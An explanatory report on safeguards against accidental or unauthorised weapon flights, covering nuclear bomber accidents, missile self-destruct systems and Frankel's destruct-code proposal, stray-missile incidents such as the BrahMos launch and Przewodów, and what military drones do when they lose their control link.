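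Air Force aircraft had 25 nuclear weapons accidents between February 1950 and January 1968, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome*, named after Strategic Air Command's main airborne alert operation. Some of these aircraft were on training or ferry flights rather than airborne alert.

The ban on arming bombs before the turning point gave less protection against a nuclear explosion than it seemed to. In 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, with two hydrogen bombs aboard. Both were set to "safe", yet the force of the crash set off mechanical actions inside them, as the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety Issues, 1957-1986* (2014) recounts.

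A bomb could also contaminate the ground without a nuclear explosion. According to the National Security Archive, the bombers of the 1960s carried weapons whose fissile material was permanently built in and surrounded by high explosive, so an accident could scatter plutonium. This happened in January 1966, when a B-52 on airborne alert collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares in southern Spain. More than 1,600 Air Force personnel worked on the clean-up. The Air Force tracked 26 people whose exposure to plutonium might have been more serious, and concluded as late as 2001 that exposure had been minimal.

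Senior Defense Department officials had been trying to end airborne alert for several years, according to Unredacted (2013), the National Security Archive's blog. The flights continued after the Palomares accident in Spain, and two years later another B-52 on airborne alert crashed near Thule with four hydrogen bombs aboard. The Soviet Government protested that it had warned Washington about such flights after Palomares.

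The Thule crash may also have caused a false warning. In a reminiscence passed on by J. Jason Wentworth, the bomber hit the cable of an alarm system designed to report nuclear explosions, and SAC briefly believed that a bomb had struck the base. The story rests on one man's memory, and nobody has corroborated it. The danger was plausible, though. In May 1958, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had warned that the United States might mistake an accidental explosion of one of its own bombs for a surprise attack.

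The day after the Thule crash, SAC ordered nuclear weapons removed from its airborne alert aircraft, according to Nukestrat, a website on nuclear weapons policy. In 1969 SAC was still flying a mission called Thule Monitor. A bomber did not need hydrogen bombs to report whether the Thule station was still there, as one reportedly did in 1961.

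## Missiles and the command to destroy them in flight

SAC could recall a bomber, but a ballistic missile has no crew to turn it round. Once its engines burn out, it coasts to its target within about half an hour, and the only ways to stop it are to destroy it or disarm its warhead. Engineers fit test missiles and space rockets with a command destruct system for this purpose. As far as outsiders can tell, most armed forces leave this system off the nuclear ballistic missiles they deploy, largely because an enemy might learn to use it.

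### How a test range ends a flight

A flight termination system destroys a rocket that strays. Radars on the ground, usually together with instruments on board, measure the rocket's position and velocity many times a second. A computer then predicts the impact point, the place where the rocket would come down if its thrust stopped at that moment. Leaving out air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a rocket at height *h*, climbing at speed *u* and moving sideways at speed *v*, would fall for

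*t* = (*u* + √(*u*² + 2*gh*)) / *g*

and land a distance *vt* away, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A rocket 30 kilometres up, climbing at 800 metres per second and moving sideways at 600, would fall for about 195 seconds and land 117 kilometres away.

Before a launch, safety engineers draw limit lines on a map to protect towns, shipping and neighbouring countries. These lines resemble a geofence, except that they limit where the wreckage would land, not where the rocket is. If the predicted impact point reaches a line, the flight has to end.

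In the older arrangement, a range safety officer watches the impact point and sends a coded radio command to destroy the rocket. A receiver on board checks the code to guard against stray signals, then fires explosive charges that cut open the fuel tanks or split the casing of a solid-fuel motor. In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, the physicist Sherman Frankel (1990) recalls that an officer destroyed the boosters of the space shuttle *Challenger* this way after the shuttle broke up, and that another officer came within seconds of destroying a Trident II missile on its third test. Newer rockets often carry the limit lines on board and determine automatically whether to self-destruct. They don't depend on a radio link, but they also lack an officer who might notice absurd data.

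The lines need a margin, because the impact point moves much faster than the rocket. If the rocket in the example keeps climbing at the same speed and accelerates sideways at 10 metres per second every second, its impact point moves at about 3 kilometres per second. During a three-second delay, the impact point would move about 9 kilometres. A wide margin protects the town but sometimes means destroying an expensive rocket that could have recovered.

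### Starship's late break-up

On 20 April 2023 SpaceX launched its first complete Starship from Boca Chica, Texas. The FAA (2023), the American regulator of space launches, wrote in its letter closing the investigation that the rocket left its expected path and that its onboard safety system issued a destruct command. Starship broke up only "after an unexpected delay".

Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, said that the system took nearly a minute to blow up the rocket, according to Fortune (2023). Insurance Journal (2023) says he gave a figure of about 40 seconds, but describes the command itself as late. A late command suggests a problem in the sensors or software, while a late break-up suggests that the charges did too little damage. The regulator's version is more reliable because the agency had reviewed the full accident report. The agency did not publish that report, so the exact cause of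 the delay remains unclear.

In the invented example, 40 seconds under thrust would move the impact point by about 136 kilometres. Starship's impact point probably moved much less, because the rocket was tumbling and several of its engines had failed. Even so, the command did not prove that the flight had ended, since the flight continued for most of a minute afterwards. The charges still had to fire and open the tanks, and the thrust had to stop.

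SpaceX afterwards announced an "enhanced and requalified" termination system. "Requalified" implies that the original had already passed its qualification tests. Like the back-up fuze on the M85 bomblet, the system is tested in flight only when something else has gone wrong. The FAA listed 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the safety system.

### Why nuclear missiles go without

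Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* quotes the journalist Eric Schlosser's account of why the Strategic Air Command (SAC) refused to put command destruct on operational missiles. SAC used it on missiles in flight tests, but feared that if operational missiles had it, the Soviets might find a way to detonate them all in mid-flight. General Thomas Power of SAC objected that a recall or self-destruct mechanism would let people with inside knowledge "dud" the weapon.

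A false destruct command on a test range destroys one rocket, but an enemy with a stolen code could cause a common-cause failure across a nuclear force at a moment of its choosing. The owner might not discover the theft until its missiles began to explode. Fear of this might tempt a government to strike first in a crisis.

Frankel stated in 1990 that American nuclear missiles had no means of remote destruction. Other countries' practice is harder to establish because governments keep such details secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* says that India's nuclear-armed missiles have a self-destruct mechanism. If so, India may be an exception, though a mechanism triggered by the missile's own measurements rather than a remote command would give an enemy no radio channel to seize.

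### Frankel's proposal

Frankel wanted to give nuclear missiles "destructive action links", named after permissive action links, the electronic locks that stop crews from using certain nuclear weapons without a code. American naval weapons did not even have those locks at the time.

Frankel pointed out that in the Accidents Agreement of 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union had each already promised to make every effort to "render harmless or destroy" a weapon involved in an accidental or unauthorised launch. He searched the archives of the Air Force and its contractors, and asked former senior officials, but found no official study of how to do this. His legal argument is a little weaker than he suggests, because a promise to make every effort after a launch is not clearly a promise to build the equipment beforehand.

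Under his proposal, sensors at the missile field and early-warning satellites would report each launch to a control centre. The people entitled to order a launch would decide whether it was unauthorised. If it was, the centre would send a destruct code by satellite and tell the target country where to look, so that it could watch the missile's destruction and hold its fire.

Frankel preferred to destroy the missile midway, far above the Earth, because its engines would probably burn out before anyone had decided whether to destroy it. Disarming the warhead by radio would be cheaper, but the target country could not see that it had worked. It might not trust a conventional explosion either, because the attacker could stage one while the warhead flew on. Frankel therefore considered setting off the warhead itself at very low yield, since satellites could detect the X-rays. A cruise missile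 could instead turn towards the ocean and climb to where radar could detect it.

The transmitter would be surprisingly small. Frankel assumed a satellite in high orbit broadcasting 50 codes six times each over ten minutes. The power needed is

*P* = 100 × *kTB* × 4π*R*² / (*GA*) ≈ 12 watts,

where *kTB* is the natural noise in the missile's receiver, *R* the distance, *G* the factor by which the satellite's dish concentrates the signal, and *A* the effective area of the missile's antenna. The factor of 100 is a margin over the noise.

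The calculation does not account for jamming, but this is a smaller weakness than it seems because the target country would want the code to arrive after an accidental launch. In a deliberate attack, the target country would want to send the code itself, so the security of the code matters more than the strength of the signal.

### Could an enemy take over the channel?

Each missile would hold a secret random 32-bit number, one of about 4.3 billion possibilities, and destroy itself only on receiving that number. If the receiver accepted only 100 attempts, the chance of guessing the number would be about 1 in 43 million. If it accepted all 300 messages in Frankel's broadcast, the chance would be about 1 in 14 million. A random number gives a codebreaker nothing to decipher, unlike an encrypted phrase such as "destroy the weapon".

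The missile would generate new codes from time to time and send them to the control centre. To hide a code on the way, it would combine each bit with a secret key, writing 1 where the two bits match and 0 where they differ. The centre has a copy of the key and repeats the operation. Frankel illustrates this with six bits:

| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| New destruct code | 0 1 1 0 1 0 |
| Secret key | 1 1 0 1 1 0 |
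| Message on the line | 0 1 0 0 1 1 |
| Message combined with the key again | 0 1 1 0 1 0 |

An eavesdropper who has the message but not the key learns nothing about the code, because every possible code is equally consistent with the message. This holds only if the key is truly random and the missile never uses it twice.

Theft of the codes is the harder problem. Frankel suggested storing groups of codes at separate sites, or splitting each code so that, say, any two of three centres could reconstruct it. If each centre had a 1 percent chance of leaking its part and the leaks were independent, the chance of a whole code leaking would be about 3 in 10,000. If each centre had a 10 percent chance of being unavailable, at least two would still be available 97 percent of the time. But a single spy with access to all three centres would defeat the scheme.

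Frankel conceded that nothing reduces the risk of espionage to zero. He quoted the former national security adviser McGeorge Bundy: "The President would want to be told that there is no risk." Frankel proposed a disable code to address this. Once the government had irrevocably decided to attack, it could use the code to permanently switch off the destruct device on each missile, before launch or in flight. A stolen destruct code would then be useless.

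The option to disable the device answers SAC's fear better than cryptography alone, but a government that uses it and then discovers that the launch was a mistake can no longer stop the missiles. The disable code also has to reach the missiles. A prudent government would send it before launch over lines it controls, since an enemy with the destruct code could otherwise jam the disable code and destroy the missiles first. Frankel shows that the problem is manageable, but he goes too far in claiming that no scientific, cryptographic or logical reason remained to reject the device on security grounds, because his argument assumes that engineers would build the system without mistakes.

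### Faulty devices and tempted commanders

The device might also destroy a missile without a command. If this happened to 1 missile in 1,000, a force of 1,000 would lose one, probably far fewer than would fail for ordinary reasons. A flaw common to every device would be much worse. Retired submarine commanders told Frankel that they disliked the added complexity and unreliability, though they objected even more to locks that could prevent them from firing. He gives no failure rate for the device and no rate of unauthorised launches, so readers cannot calculate from his paper whether the device's benefits outweigh its risks.

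The objection that commanders would launch more readily is harder to answer, and Frankel partly accepted it. A missile takes about 20 minutes to arrive after the decision to launch, and a government with the device could use that time to check whether a warning was real. Frankel thought this might make a threat to launch on warning more believable, and so deter an attack. But he thought it unrealistic that a president would use the device to "play chicken".

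The bomber alert gives some reason to doubt this, since the recall rule made the Air Force more willing to launch on weak evidence. SAC's bombers also turned back if they heard nothing, whereas a missile flies on unless the code reaches it and the device works. Suppose that a government launches 50 missiles on a false warning and can destroy each with 99 percent reliability. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

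1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39.

The same device would stop a single stray missile 99 times in 100, so it is a good safeguard against one unauthorised launch. It does not justify giving a hasty order to launch. The other side would also see 50 missiles coming, and would have to decide within the same 20 minutes whether to believe a telephone call.

### Siberia Airlines Flight 1812

On 4 October 2001 a Ukrainian crew in Crimea fired an S-200 anti-aircraft missile at a target drone during an exercise. The missile missed the drone and homed in on a Russian airliner flying over the Black Sea from Tel Aviv to Novosibirsk. All 78 people aboard died, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Tupolev Tu-154M RA-85693, Thursday 4 October 2001*, which quotes the official accident report.

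An S-200 steers towards radar waves that a ground station bounces off the target, so it can follow another aircraft in the same beam. The exercise had two safeguards against this, a closed area and a command to destroy the missile. Most of the evidence on both comes from a 2016 interview that Sergei Balabanov, a retired officer of Ukraine's security service, gave to the Russian tabloid Komsomolskaya Pravda.

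Balabanov said that Ukraine had closed the area out to 180 kilometres, although the missile had a rated range of 255. BreakingNews.ie reported that Russia's commission of inquiry found the missile had flown 248 kilometres (154 miles) in 220 seconds. At that average speed, it would have passed the 180-kilometre mark about a minute before it reached the airliner. Closing the area out to the missile's full rated range would have covered the airliner without relying on a radio or a quick decision.

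He also said the crew reported that guidance was lost and a self-destruct command was needed, but the general in charge argued with them about another shot instead. If this is true, the safeguard was available and a person failed to use it. But the claim relies only on his memory of events 15 years earlier. He had opposed the exercise from the start, and Russia's Investigative Committee republished the interview while the two countries were in conflict.

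Russia investigated and formally accused Ukraine, but did not use force. Officials in both countries at first dismissed American reports of a missile. About a week later, the head of Ukraine's security council conceded that an accidental hit might have caused the crash, according to ABC News' *Russian and Ukrainian Officials*. Ukraine paid compensation, but a Ukrainian court later held that the investigators had not proved that a Ukrainian missile was responsible, as The Moscow Times' *Ukrainian Court Decides Missile Not Behind Crash* reported. The physical evidence for the missile is strong, and the main uncertainty is why nobody destroyed it in time.

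### The BrahMos that landed in Pakistan

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched a supersonic cruise missile, almost certainly a BrahMos, which crashed near the Pakistani town of Mian Channu. Pakistani officials said it carried no live warhead. It damaged property but injured no one. The Federation of American Scientists at first thought this was the only time one nuclear-armed state had accidentally fired a missile into another, then added that a Soviet missile had landed in China in 1986.

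The BrahMos had safeguards before launch, including mechanical and software locks and launch codes. India first blamed the accidental launch on a "technical malfunction". Janes reported that India's inquiry later blamed three officers for departing from procedure and that the Air Force dismissed them. In court, the Air Force said the missile's combat connectors had "remained connected to the junction box" before a convoy moved off, according to Samaa TV's *IAF admits this failure behind accidental BrahMos missile firing into Pakistan*. One of the dismissed officers said he could not have prevented the launch and accused two others of overriding on-screen warnings.

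The Federation of American Scientists says that the missile does not seem to have a self-destruct mechanism, so India could not abort the flight after launch. Indian defence sources claimed that "certain factors" had kept the programmed target out of danger. The Federation suggests that the missile may have had a wartime route in its memory but no selected target, which would resemble the peacetime practice of aiming missiles at the open ocean.

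A limit line at the border could in principle have helped. According to Pakistan's timings, its radar detected the missile about three minutes before it crossed. But a missile meant to hit Pakistan in a war must be able to cross the border, so the crew would need to remove the limit when a real order came. Frankel's disable code has much the same problem, although an onboard limit would not depend on a destruct signal that an enemy could steal.

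Pakistan did not fire back, but it suspended military and civilian flights for nearly six hours and reportedly kept frontline bases and strike aircraft on high alert until 14 March. India did not use the military hotline and took two days to admit the accident. A lawyer for the Indian government later told a court that the launch "could have led to a situation of war" (The Wire, *Misfired BrahMos which landed in Pakistan could have led to warlike situation*).

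The two countries still dispute basic facts. Pakistan placed the start of the flight near Sirsa, while Indian officials placed it near Ambala, almost 175 kilometres away. Unless the missile slowed sharply, Pakistan's own figures are also inconsistent, because they imply an average speed of about 550 metres per second inside Pakistan, well below the Mach 2.5 to 3 that its officials announced. An air force that tracks a stray missile badly might also misjudge its destination.

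Pakistan asked India whether the missile had a self-destruct mechanism and, if so, why it had failed, according to Dawn's *Why did India fail to immediately inform about accidental missile launch*. It demanded a joint investigation and rejected the Indian inquiry's outcome. Some Pakistani analysts, including Atia Ali Kazmi, doubt that the launch was an accident. In 2024 the two countries still had no agreement to notify each other of cruise missile tests, according to Stimson Center's *Political incentives will determine the next India-Pakistan missile agreement*.

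### The missile at Przewodów

On 15 November 2022, during a large Russian missile attack on Ukraine, an explosion killed two men in Przewodów, a Polish village about six kilometres from the border. Poland belongs to NATO, so a Russian strike there could have drawn the alliance into the war.

Polish investigators concluded that the missile that fell in Przewodów was a Ukrainian S-300 air-defence missile. European Pravda's *Polish Investigators Say Ukrainian Air Defence Missile Fell in Przewodów* (2023) cites a source close to the inquiry, who said that Ukraine had fired two missiles at one target and that the second flew on after the first hit it. The second missile's self-destruct mechanism should have destroyed it at a certain height but did not, and the source did not know why. The investigators ruled out a launch from Russia or Belarus because the missile could fly no more than 90 kilometres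 and Belarus was 150 kilometres away.

Firing two missiles at each target makes a hit more likely, but it also means that self-destruction has to work routinely, not just in emergencies. Suppose that a country fires pairs at 50 incoming missiles and the first of each pair always hits. The other 50 then have to destroy themselves, and if 1 percent fail, one falls intact about every second raid. (These are illustrative numbers, and no public source gives the S-300's actual failure rate.)

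Poland treated the explosion as an accident. According to The Kyiv Independent's *Polish official*, a Polish-American team examined the fragments and the crater, and calculated the direction the missile had come from and how much fuel it had used. These findings are fairly good evidence of where the missile came from, but weaker evidence of why it failed to destroy itself.

Kyiv denied that its missile was responsible. In 2022 Polish prosecutors reportedly refused to let Ukraine join the investigation. In 2023 Poland's justice minister complained that Ukraine was not cooperating. A Ukrainian official replied that Poland's conclusions could not be final until Ukraine's commission had reported, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine does not consider investigation into Przewodów missile crash complete* (2023).

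A similar incident occurred six weeks after the explosion. Belarus said it had shot down a Ukrainian S-300 missile over the Brest region on 29 December and was considering whether the incident was an accident or a deliberate provocation, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Belarus Defence Ministry considering two versions of Ukraine's missile falling* (2022). Ukraine offered to investigate. If the Belarusian account is right, this missile too had crossed a border without destroying itself.

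Poland later suspended its investigation of the Przewodów explosion, citing a lack of Ukrainian cooperation, according to Oleksandra Amru's *The investigation into the fall of the rocket in Pshevodovo was suspended*. Prosecutors were still waiting for Ukraine to answer their requests.

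## Military drones that lost their control link

A large military drone has a better safe state than a missile, because it can circle, fly home and land. Like SAC's bombers, it needs a rule for what to do when it loses contact, but it has no crew to notice when the rule no longer makes sense. The usual rule is to wait for the link to return and, if it doesn't, fly to a place chosen in advance. In three American cases between 2009 and 2017, the drone flew off on its own instead.

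### From silence to landing

A lost-link procedure starts with a timer. For the Shadow, a small reconnaissance drone launched by catapult, the US Air Force's undated *RQ-7B Adverse Procedures* sets the timer at 15 seconds.

The Shadow then flies straight to a holding point, at no more than 2,000 feet above the ground, and circles there. If the link has not come back after an hour, the drone cuts its engine to avoid damaging the parachute, which it then opens. The parachute works only between 500 and 2,000 feet above the ground, presumably because a lower opening would be too late and a higher one would let the wind carry the drone away. The crew loads the whole plan before launch.

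Other drones have more options. Some climb to regain line of sight to a distant antenna. Over flat ground, the radio horizon in kilometres is roughly 4.1√*h*, where *h* is the aircraft's height in metres, so climbing from 600 metres to 3,000 extends it from about 100 kilometres to 225. Meanwhile, the crew tries back-up links, such as another frequency or a second control station. The aircraft's transponder can also send a code to tell air traffic controllers that the link is lost. If the link stays down, the aircraft flies a stored route and lands, if it can land by itself. Otherwise, it circles until its fuel runs out or comes down at a spot chosen in advance.

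Loss of the control link can be hard to detect because the link has two parts. The command link carries orders up to the aircraft, and the return link carries pictures and instrument readings down. If only the return link fails, the crew loses the pictures and readings, but the aircraft still receives a signal and may not start its lost-link procedure. The crew may then have to switch off its own transmitter to trigger the procedure.

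### When the plan goes out of date

The crew has to make sure beforehand that the stored route clears the terrain and avoids other aircraft, and that the drone will have enough fuel to fly it. Suppose a drone that cruises at 200 kilometres an hour is 400 kilometres from base. In still air it needs two hours to get home. Against a 50-kilometre-an-hour headwind it needs two hours and 40 minutes, and if it has to circle for half an hour first, it needs fuel for three hours and ten minutes.

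The plan must also cover any weapons on board. The software should block their release once the link is gone, and the holding point should not be over a town. People at the landing site need to know that the aircraft may arrive with a live missile.

A lost-link plan that was safe at take-off can be dangerous hours later. If a crew plans a direct flight home at 2,000 metres and the mission then moves to the far side of a 3,000-metre ridge, a drone that loses its link there will follow the plan and hit the ridge. The crew therefore has to revise the plan whenever the mission moves, which is easy to neglect because the plan is rarely needed.

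A change of crew is an obvious weak point. On 4 September 2017, a new crew took over a Predator, an older armed drone, about 16 hours into a mission in the Middle East or Central Asia, and lost the link within a minute, so an earlier crew had probably entered the emergency route stored in its memory. According to the US Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, radar controllers and a fighter searched along the route but made no certain sighting, and nobody found the wreckage. The board could not explain the loss of the link. It reported no error in the route, and the aircraft may have crashed before flying it.

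### The Fire Scout near Washington

On 2 August 2010, the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter weighing up to 3,150 pounds, from its Patuxent River air station in Maryland. FlightGlobal (2010) reported that operators lost contact about 75 minutes after take-off. A Navy spokesman quoted in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* said the software should have flown the helicopter straight back and landed it. Instead, it flew 23 miles (37 kilometres) north-northwest at 2,000 feet and entered restricted airspace around Washington.

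The operators restored the link by switching to another ground control station, then commanded the helicopter to land. IEEE Spectrum, citing the New York Times, says the helicopter was without control for about 30 minutes, and adds that the authorities nearly sent fighters to intercept it. Defense Update's *Runaway FireScout Roams over Washington* (2010) gives 20 minutes, citing CNN, and says the helicopter was still about 40 miles from the capital when it turned back.

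The Navy blamed a software fault that let the helicopter deviate from its programmed procedure. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that a command apparently arrived just as the lost-link routine was about to start, and that the helicopter then abandoned the routine. The article names no source for this, but it is plausible, because a fading link can let a few messages through before it fails completely. If one of these cancels the return and the program has no second trigger to restart it, the aircraft keeps flying. The helicopter's transponder sent the lost-link code, which suggests that the software had detected the loss but that a fault kept it from responding as programmed.

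Such a fault is easy to miss in testing. If it appears in only 5 percent of link losses, when a command arrives at the wrong instant, 20 tests have about a 36 percent chance of missing it. A tester who cuts the link cleanly, by switching off the transmitter, might never see it. The whole fleet had flown only about 1,000 hours since December 2006, so there had probably been few link failures in flight that could trigger the fault.

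The Navy restricted how the aircraft could operate and installed new software. It had hoped to resume flights in early September, but according to FlightGlobal, they resumed on 10 October. The incident caused no reported damage. Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace* mentions no conflicts with crewed aircraft, and the transponder code had alerted controllers to keep other traffic away. Operators ended the flight safely from the second control station because they did not need the faulty return routine once they had the link back.

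### The Reaper heading for Tajikistan

The crew of an MQ-9 Reaper, an armed drone, lost control of it during a combat mission over Afghanistan on 13 September 2009. The US Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* says that the drone was on course to leave Afghan airspace, so a crewed aircraft "took proactive measures" to bring it down in the remote north. The Reaper hit a mountain, and there were no reports of civilian injuries or damage.

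A fuller account appeared a year later, when the New York Times reported on Pentagon documents published by WikiLeaks. According to the summary in *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2010), the drone was armed and flying towards the border with Tajikistan, and its controllers had repeatedly tried to regain the link. An F-15E from Bagram airfield fired a Sidewinder missile, which knocked out the drone's engine. At the last minute, the controller regained the link and steered the drone into a mountainside.

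With hindsight, the missile may have been unnecessary, because a link restored slightly earlier would have allowed the crew to fly the drone home. But nobody could have known that it was about to return, and waiting would have risked sending an armed aircraft into another country without permission. The time available for repairs in such a case can be very short. If a drone is 150 kilometres from a border and flying at 300 kilometres an hour, it will cross in 30 minutes. If a fighter needs 25 minutes to take off and reach it, the crew has five minutes to restore the link before the commander has to send the fighter. (These numbers are illustrative.)

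The fighter was a good last safeguard because it shared no radio, software or power supply with the drone. But it needed a nearby base, a known position for the drone and airspace where no enemy would shoot it down. The United States had these in Afghanistan but would not have them in every war.

The cause is much less clear than in the Fire Scout case. An Air Force spokesman quoted in Harwood's *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan* declined to speculate, and the Air Force promised an investigation. The Register later wrote that the Reaper had failed to follow its safety protocols. That is consistent with its course but does not establish whether the stored route was missing, wrong or not followed, each of which would need a different fix.

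### The Shadow in Colorado

The Register's *US military drone goes AWOL, ends up crashing into tree* (2017) reports that soldiers at Fort Huachuca, in southern Arizona, launched a Shadow drone on a training flight at 17:16 on 31 January 2017 and lost contact almost immediately. The Army searched the area, found nothing and concluded that the drone had probably broken up nearby. On 9 February a hiker found it, missing a wing, in a tree near Evergreen, just west of Denver.

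Stars and Stripes reconstructed the flight from civilian radar data. The drone flew east into New Mexico, then made a 90-degree turn and headed north. It disappeared from radar near the Colorado border after five hours and ten minutes and roughly 400 miles. It must have flown at 12,000 feet or more to clear the mountains. It flew an estimated 632 miles (about 1,020 kilometres) in total, about eight times the 77-mile range of its control link.

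The drone's speed and endurance can explain the distance. It averaged about 77 miles an hour over the part of the flight that radar tracked, and at that speed 632 miles takes a little over eight hours. The Shadow can fly for nine, and it also had strong winds from the south-west. It may well have been nearly out of fuel when it hit the tree.

Scharre told Stars and Stripes that the emergency programming might have failed and the drone "just kept flying" on its last heading. That alone doesn't explain the sharp turn in New Mexico, which implies that a stored instruction or a further fault changed the course. The Army withheld details while it investigated, and the manufacturer, Textron, would not discuss the aircraft's capabilities.

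Under the Air Force's rules for the same type, the drone should have come down by parachute a little over an hour after losing its link. However, the Army may have loaded a different plan, and losing the link just after launch is hard for any plan to handle because the aircraft is still low and climbing. The parachute also has height limits, and a runaway drone that climbs more than 2,000 feet above the ground can no longer use it.

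If the other safeguards fail, the drone flies until it runs out of fuel. Like a mine's battery running down, this limit needs no radio or software, but one 450-pound Shadow had enough fuel to cross two state borders. A Shadow can do serious damage in the air, and one collided with a C-130 transport aircraft over Afghanistan in 2011. Fuel also becomes a weaker safeguard as drones gain range. The Navy's MQ-4C Triton surveillance drone can fly about 13,700 kilometres.

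### How often a lost link ends in a crash

The best public count of American accidents is from a Washington Post investigation, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *War zones* (2014), which found that more than 400 large military drones had crashed in major accidents since September 2001. FlowingData puts the Post's count of the most severe accidents, those that destroyed the aircraft or caused at least $2 million in damage, at 194 up to December 2013. Gizmodo reported that the Post's records showed links disrupted or lost in more than a quarter of the worst crashes, which is at least 49 crashes if "the worst" means those 194.

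Lost-link procedures did not necessarily fail all 49 times, because an accident can itself cut the link. In June 2015 a fuel leak started a fire in a Predator's engine compartment. A US Air Force report found that the fire damaged the data link, the electrical system and the flight controls, a common-cause failure that left the drone unable to fly its emergency route. In August 2017 another Predator lost its link and crashed. Air Combat Command's *MQ-1B PREDATOR ACCIDENT INVESTIGATION RELEASED* reports that the investigation traced both the lost link and the crash to the probable failure of the main control module.

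Human error can also break the control link. Air Combat Command's *Pilot error leads to MQ-9A Reaper crash* describes a January 2023 accident in California that destroyed $16.1 million of government property after a pilot's mistake cut the connection.

Other cases remain unexplained, and two of them may have left a missile on the ground for someone else to find. The US Air Force's *Air Force officials release MQ-1 accident report* (2009) describes a Predator that lost contact in April 2009 while carrying a Hellfire missile and did not fly back to its base. A second Predator lost its return link the following month, and no one found the crash site, according to Air Combat Command's *Officials release MQ-1B Predator accident report* (2009). The US Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* covers a third, which also carried a Hellfire and was presumed to have crashed in Afghanistan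 in July 2011.

The Post's figures also leave out lost links that ended well. Crews routinely lose contact and usually regain it soon. The 49 crashes could have come from 490 lost links, a crash rate of 1 in 10, or from about 49,000, a rate of 1 in 1,000. Without the total, nobody can calculate how reliable the procedures are. The crash count omits near misses too, such as the Fire Scout's flight, which would not count because the helicopter landed safely.

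On 9 April 2026 a Triton, which carries no weapons, sent the code for a lost link near the Strait of Hormuz. About 70 minutes later it sent the general emergency code, then descended to 2,820 metres and disappeared from tracking, according to Ynet's *High-end $240 million US drone crashes off Hormuz; circumstances under review* (2026). The sequence would fit either a single fault that spread or a harmless loss of contact followed by a separate failure or an attack. News' *US confirms loss of $238M surveillance drone during Iran war* (2026) reports that the Navy classed the loss as a mishap and released no cause.

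### Choosing the default

Every default protects some people or equipment at the expense of others. The ratings below are rough and assume the stored plan is current and the aircraft can carry it out.

| Default | Risk to civilians | Chance of capture | Predictability to an enemy | Loss of the mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | Low on a well-chosen route | Low | High, since the destination is a known base | Usually complete, but the aircraft survives |
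| Loiter | Low until fuel runs short | Low over friendly ground, higher elsewhere | High once the enemy has seen the pattern | Small if the link returns |
| Land or ditch | Low if the site is empty | High in hostile territory | Moderate | Complete, and often the aircraft too |
| Self-destruct | Depends on who is below | Low if the charge works | High, because jamming would destroy the drone | Complete, with the aircraft |
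| Continue | Low for a camera, possibly high for a weapon | Much as before the loss | Low | Little at first |

Over friendly or empty territory, the usual sequence of circling and then returning is clearly the best. Most link losses are short, so circling saves many missions, and a drone that flies home can fly again. Self-destruction after five minutes without contact would be wasteful. An air force that lost contact for that long 20 times a year with Reapers worth $16 million each would destroy $320 million of its own aircraft, and an enemy could raise that cost by jamming.

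Choosing what a drone should do after losing its control link is harder over hostile territory. An enemy that knows the drone's return route can wait along it. The enemy may also be able to give the drone a false position, which is one explanation for how Iran captured an American RQ-170 in 2011. Varying the route makes an ambush harder but gives the crew more plans to keep up to date.

Crews that still have a link can weigh the risk of capture against safety as events unfold. In June 2020, the crew of a Reaper with a severe fuel leak over Africa had orders to crash it as hard as possible so that nobody could recover it, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reports in *Crew Ordered to Crash MQ-9 in Africa in June 2020*. When another Reaper's engine failed in the Middle East in August 2025, its crew instead chose to glide it for nearly ten minutes to a forced landing, as White (2026) reports in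 *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East*. According to the US Air Force report, the crew picked what looked like a fairly isolated patch of flat land, and the sensitive equipment was recovered before the wreckage was demolished.

A drone that has lost its control link cannot receive instructions from its crew. Its designers could program in a list of ditching sites and fit a charge that destroys only the sensitive electronics. This charge would do less harm on the ground than blowing up the whole aircraft, but it could go off by mistake during maintenance, and it would not make a Hellfire missile under the wing safe.

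Continuing the mission after losing the control link makes sense for an unarmed drone that can take photographs and bring them home. An armed drone that continues may attack on information that nobody can update, although a Pentagon rule restricts which targets a semi-autonomous weapon may engage after losing contact. The case for continuing is stronger when soldiers or pilots are relying on the drone for protection, because they would be exposed if it returned.

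### Combat drones that take orders from a fighter

Newer drones depend less on the control link to fly. The MQ-25A Stingray is an unarmed tanker for aircraft carriers. Boeing's *First US Navy MQ-25A Stingray completes test flight* (2026) describes how operators set a route of waypoints and onboard software then manages the engine, guidance and flight controls. The operators watch the flight and can change or abort the mission. If the link fails, such an aircraft can still fly, but its operators can no longer supervise it.

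The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets meant to fight alongside crewed fighters. In July 2026 one of them, Anduril's YFQ-44A, fired an air-to-air missile at a digital target. Air Force Materiel Command emphasised that humans kept oversight of weapon release. According to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*, an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A broad instructions in flight in October, and its software worked out the manoeuvres. The Air Force wants 500 of these aircraft ready for combat by 2032 and 1,000 in total.

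These demonstrations tested how the jet responds to orders, not what it does when it loses its link. If a human has to approve each shot, a jet without a link cannot fire at new targets, and the F-22 pilot loses its help mid-fight. If the jet can act on earlier approvals, it remains useful, but those approvals may be out of date within seconds when aircraft are manoeuvring.

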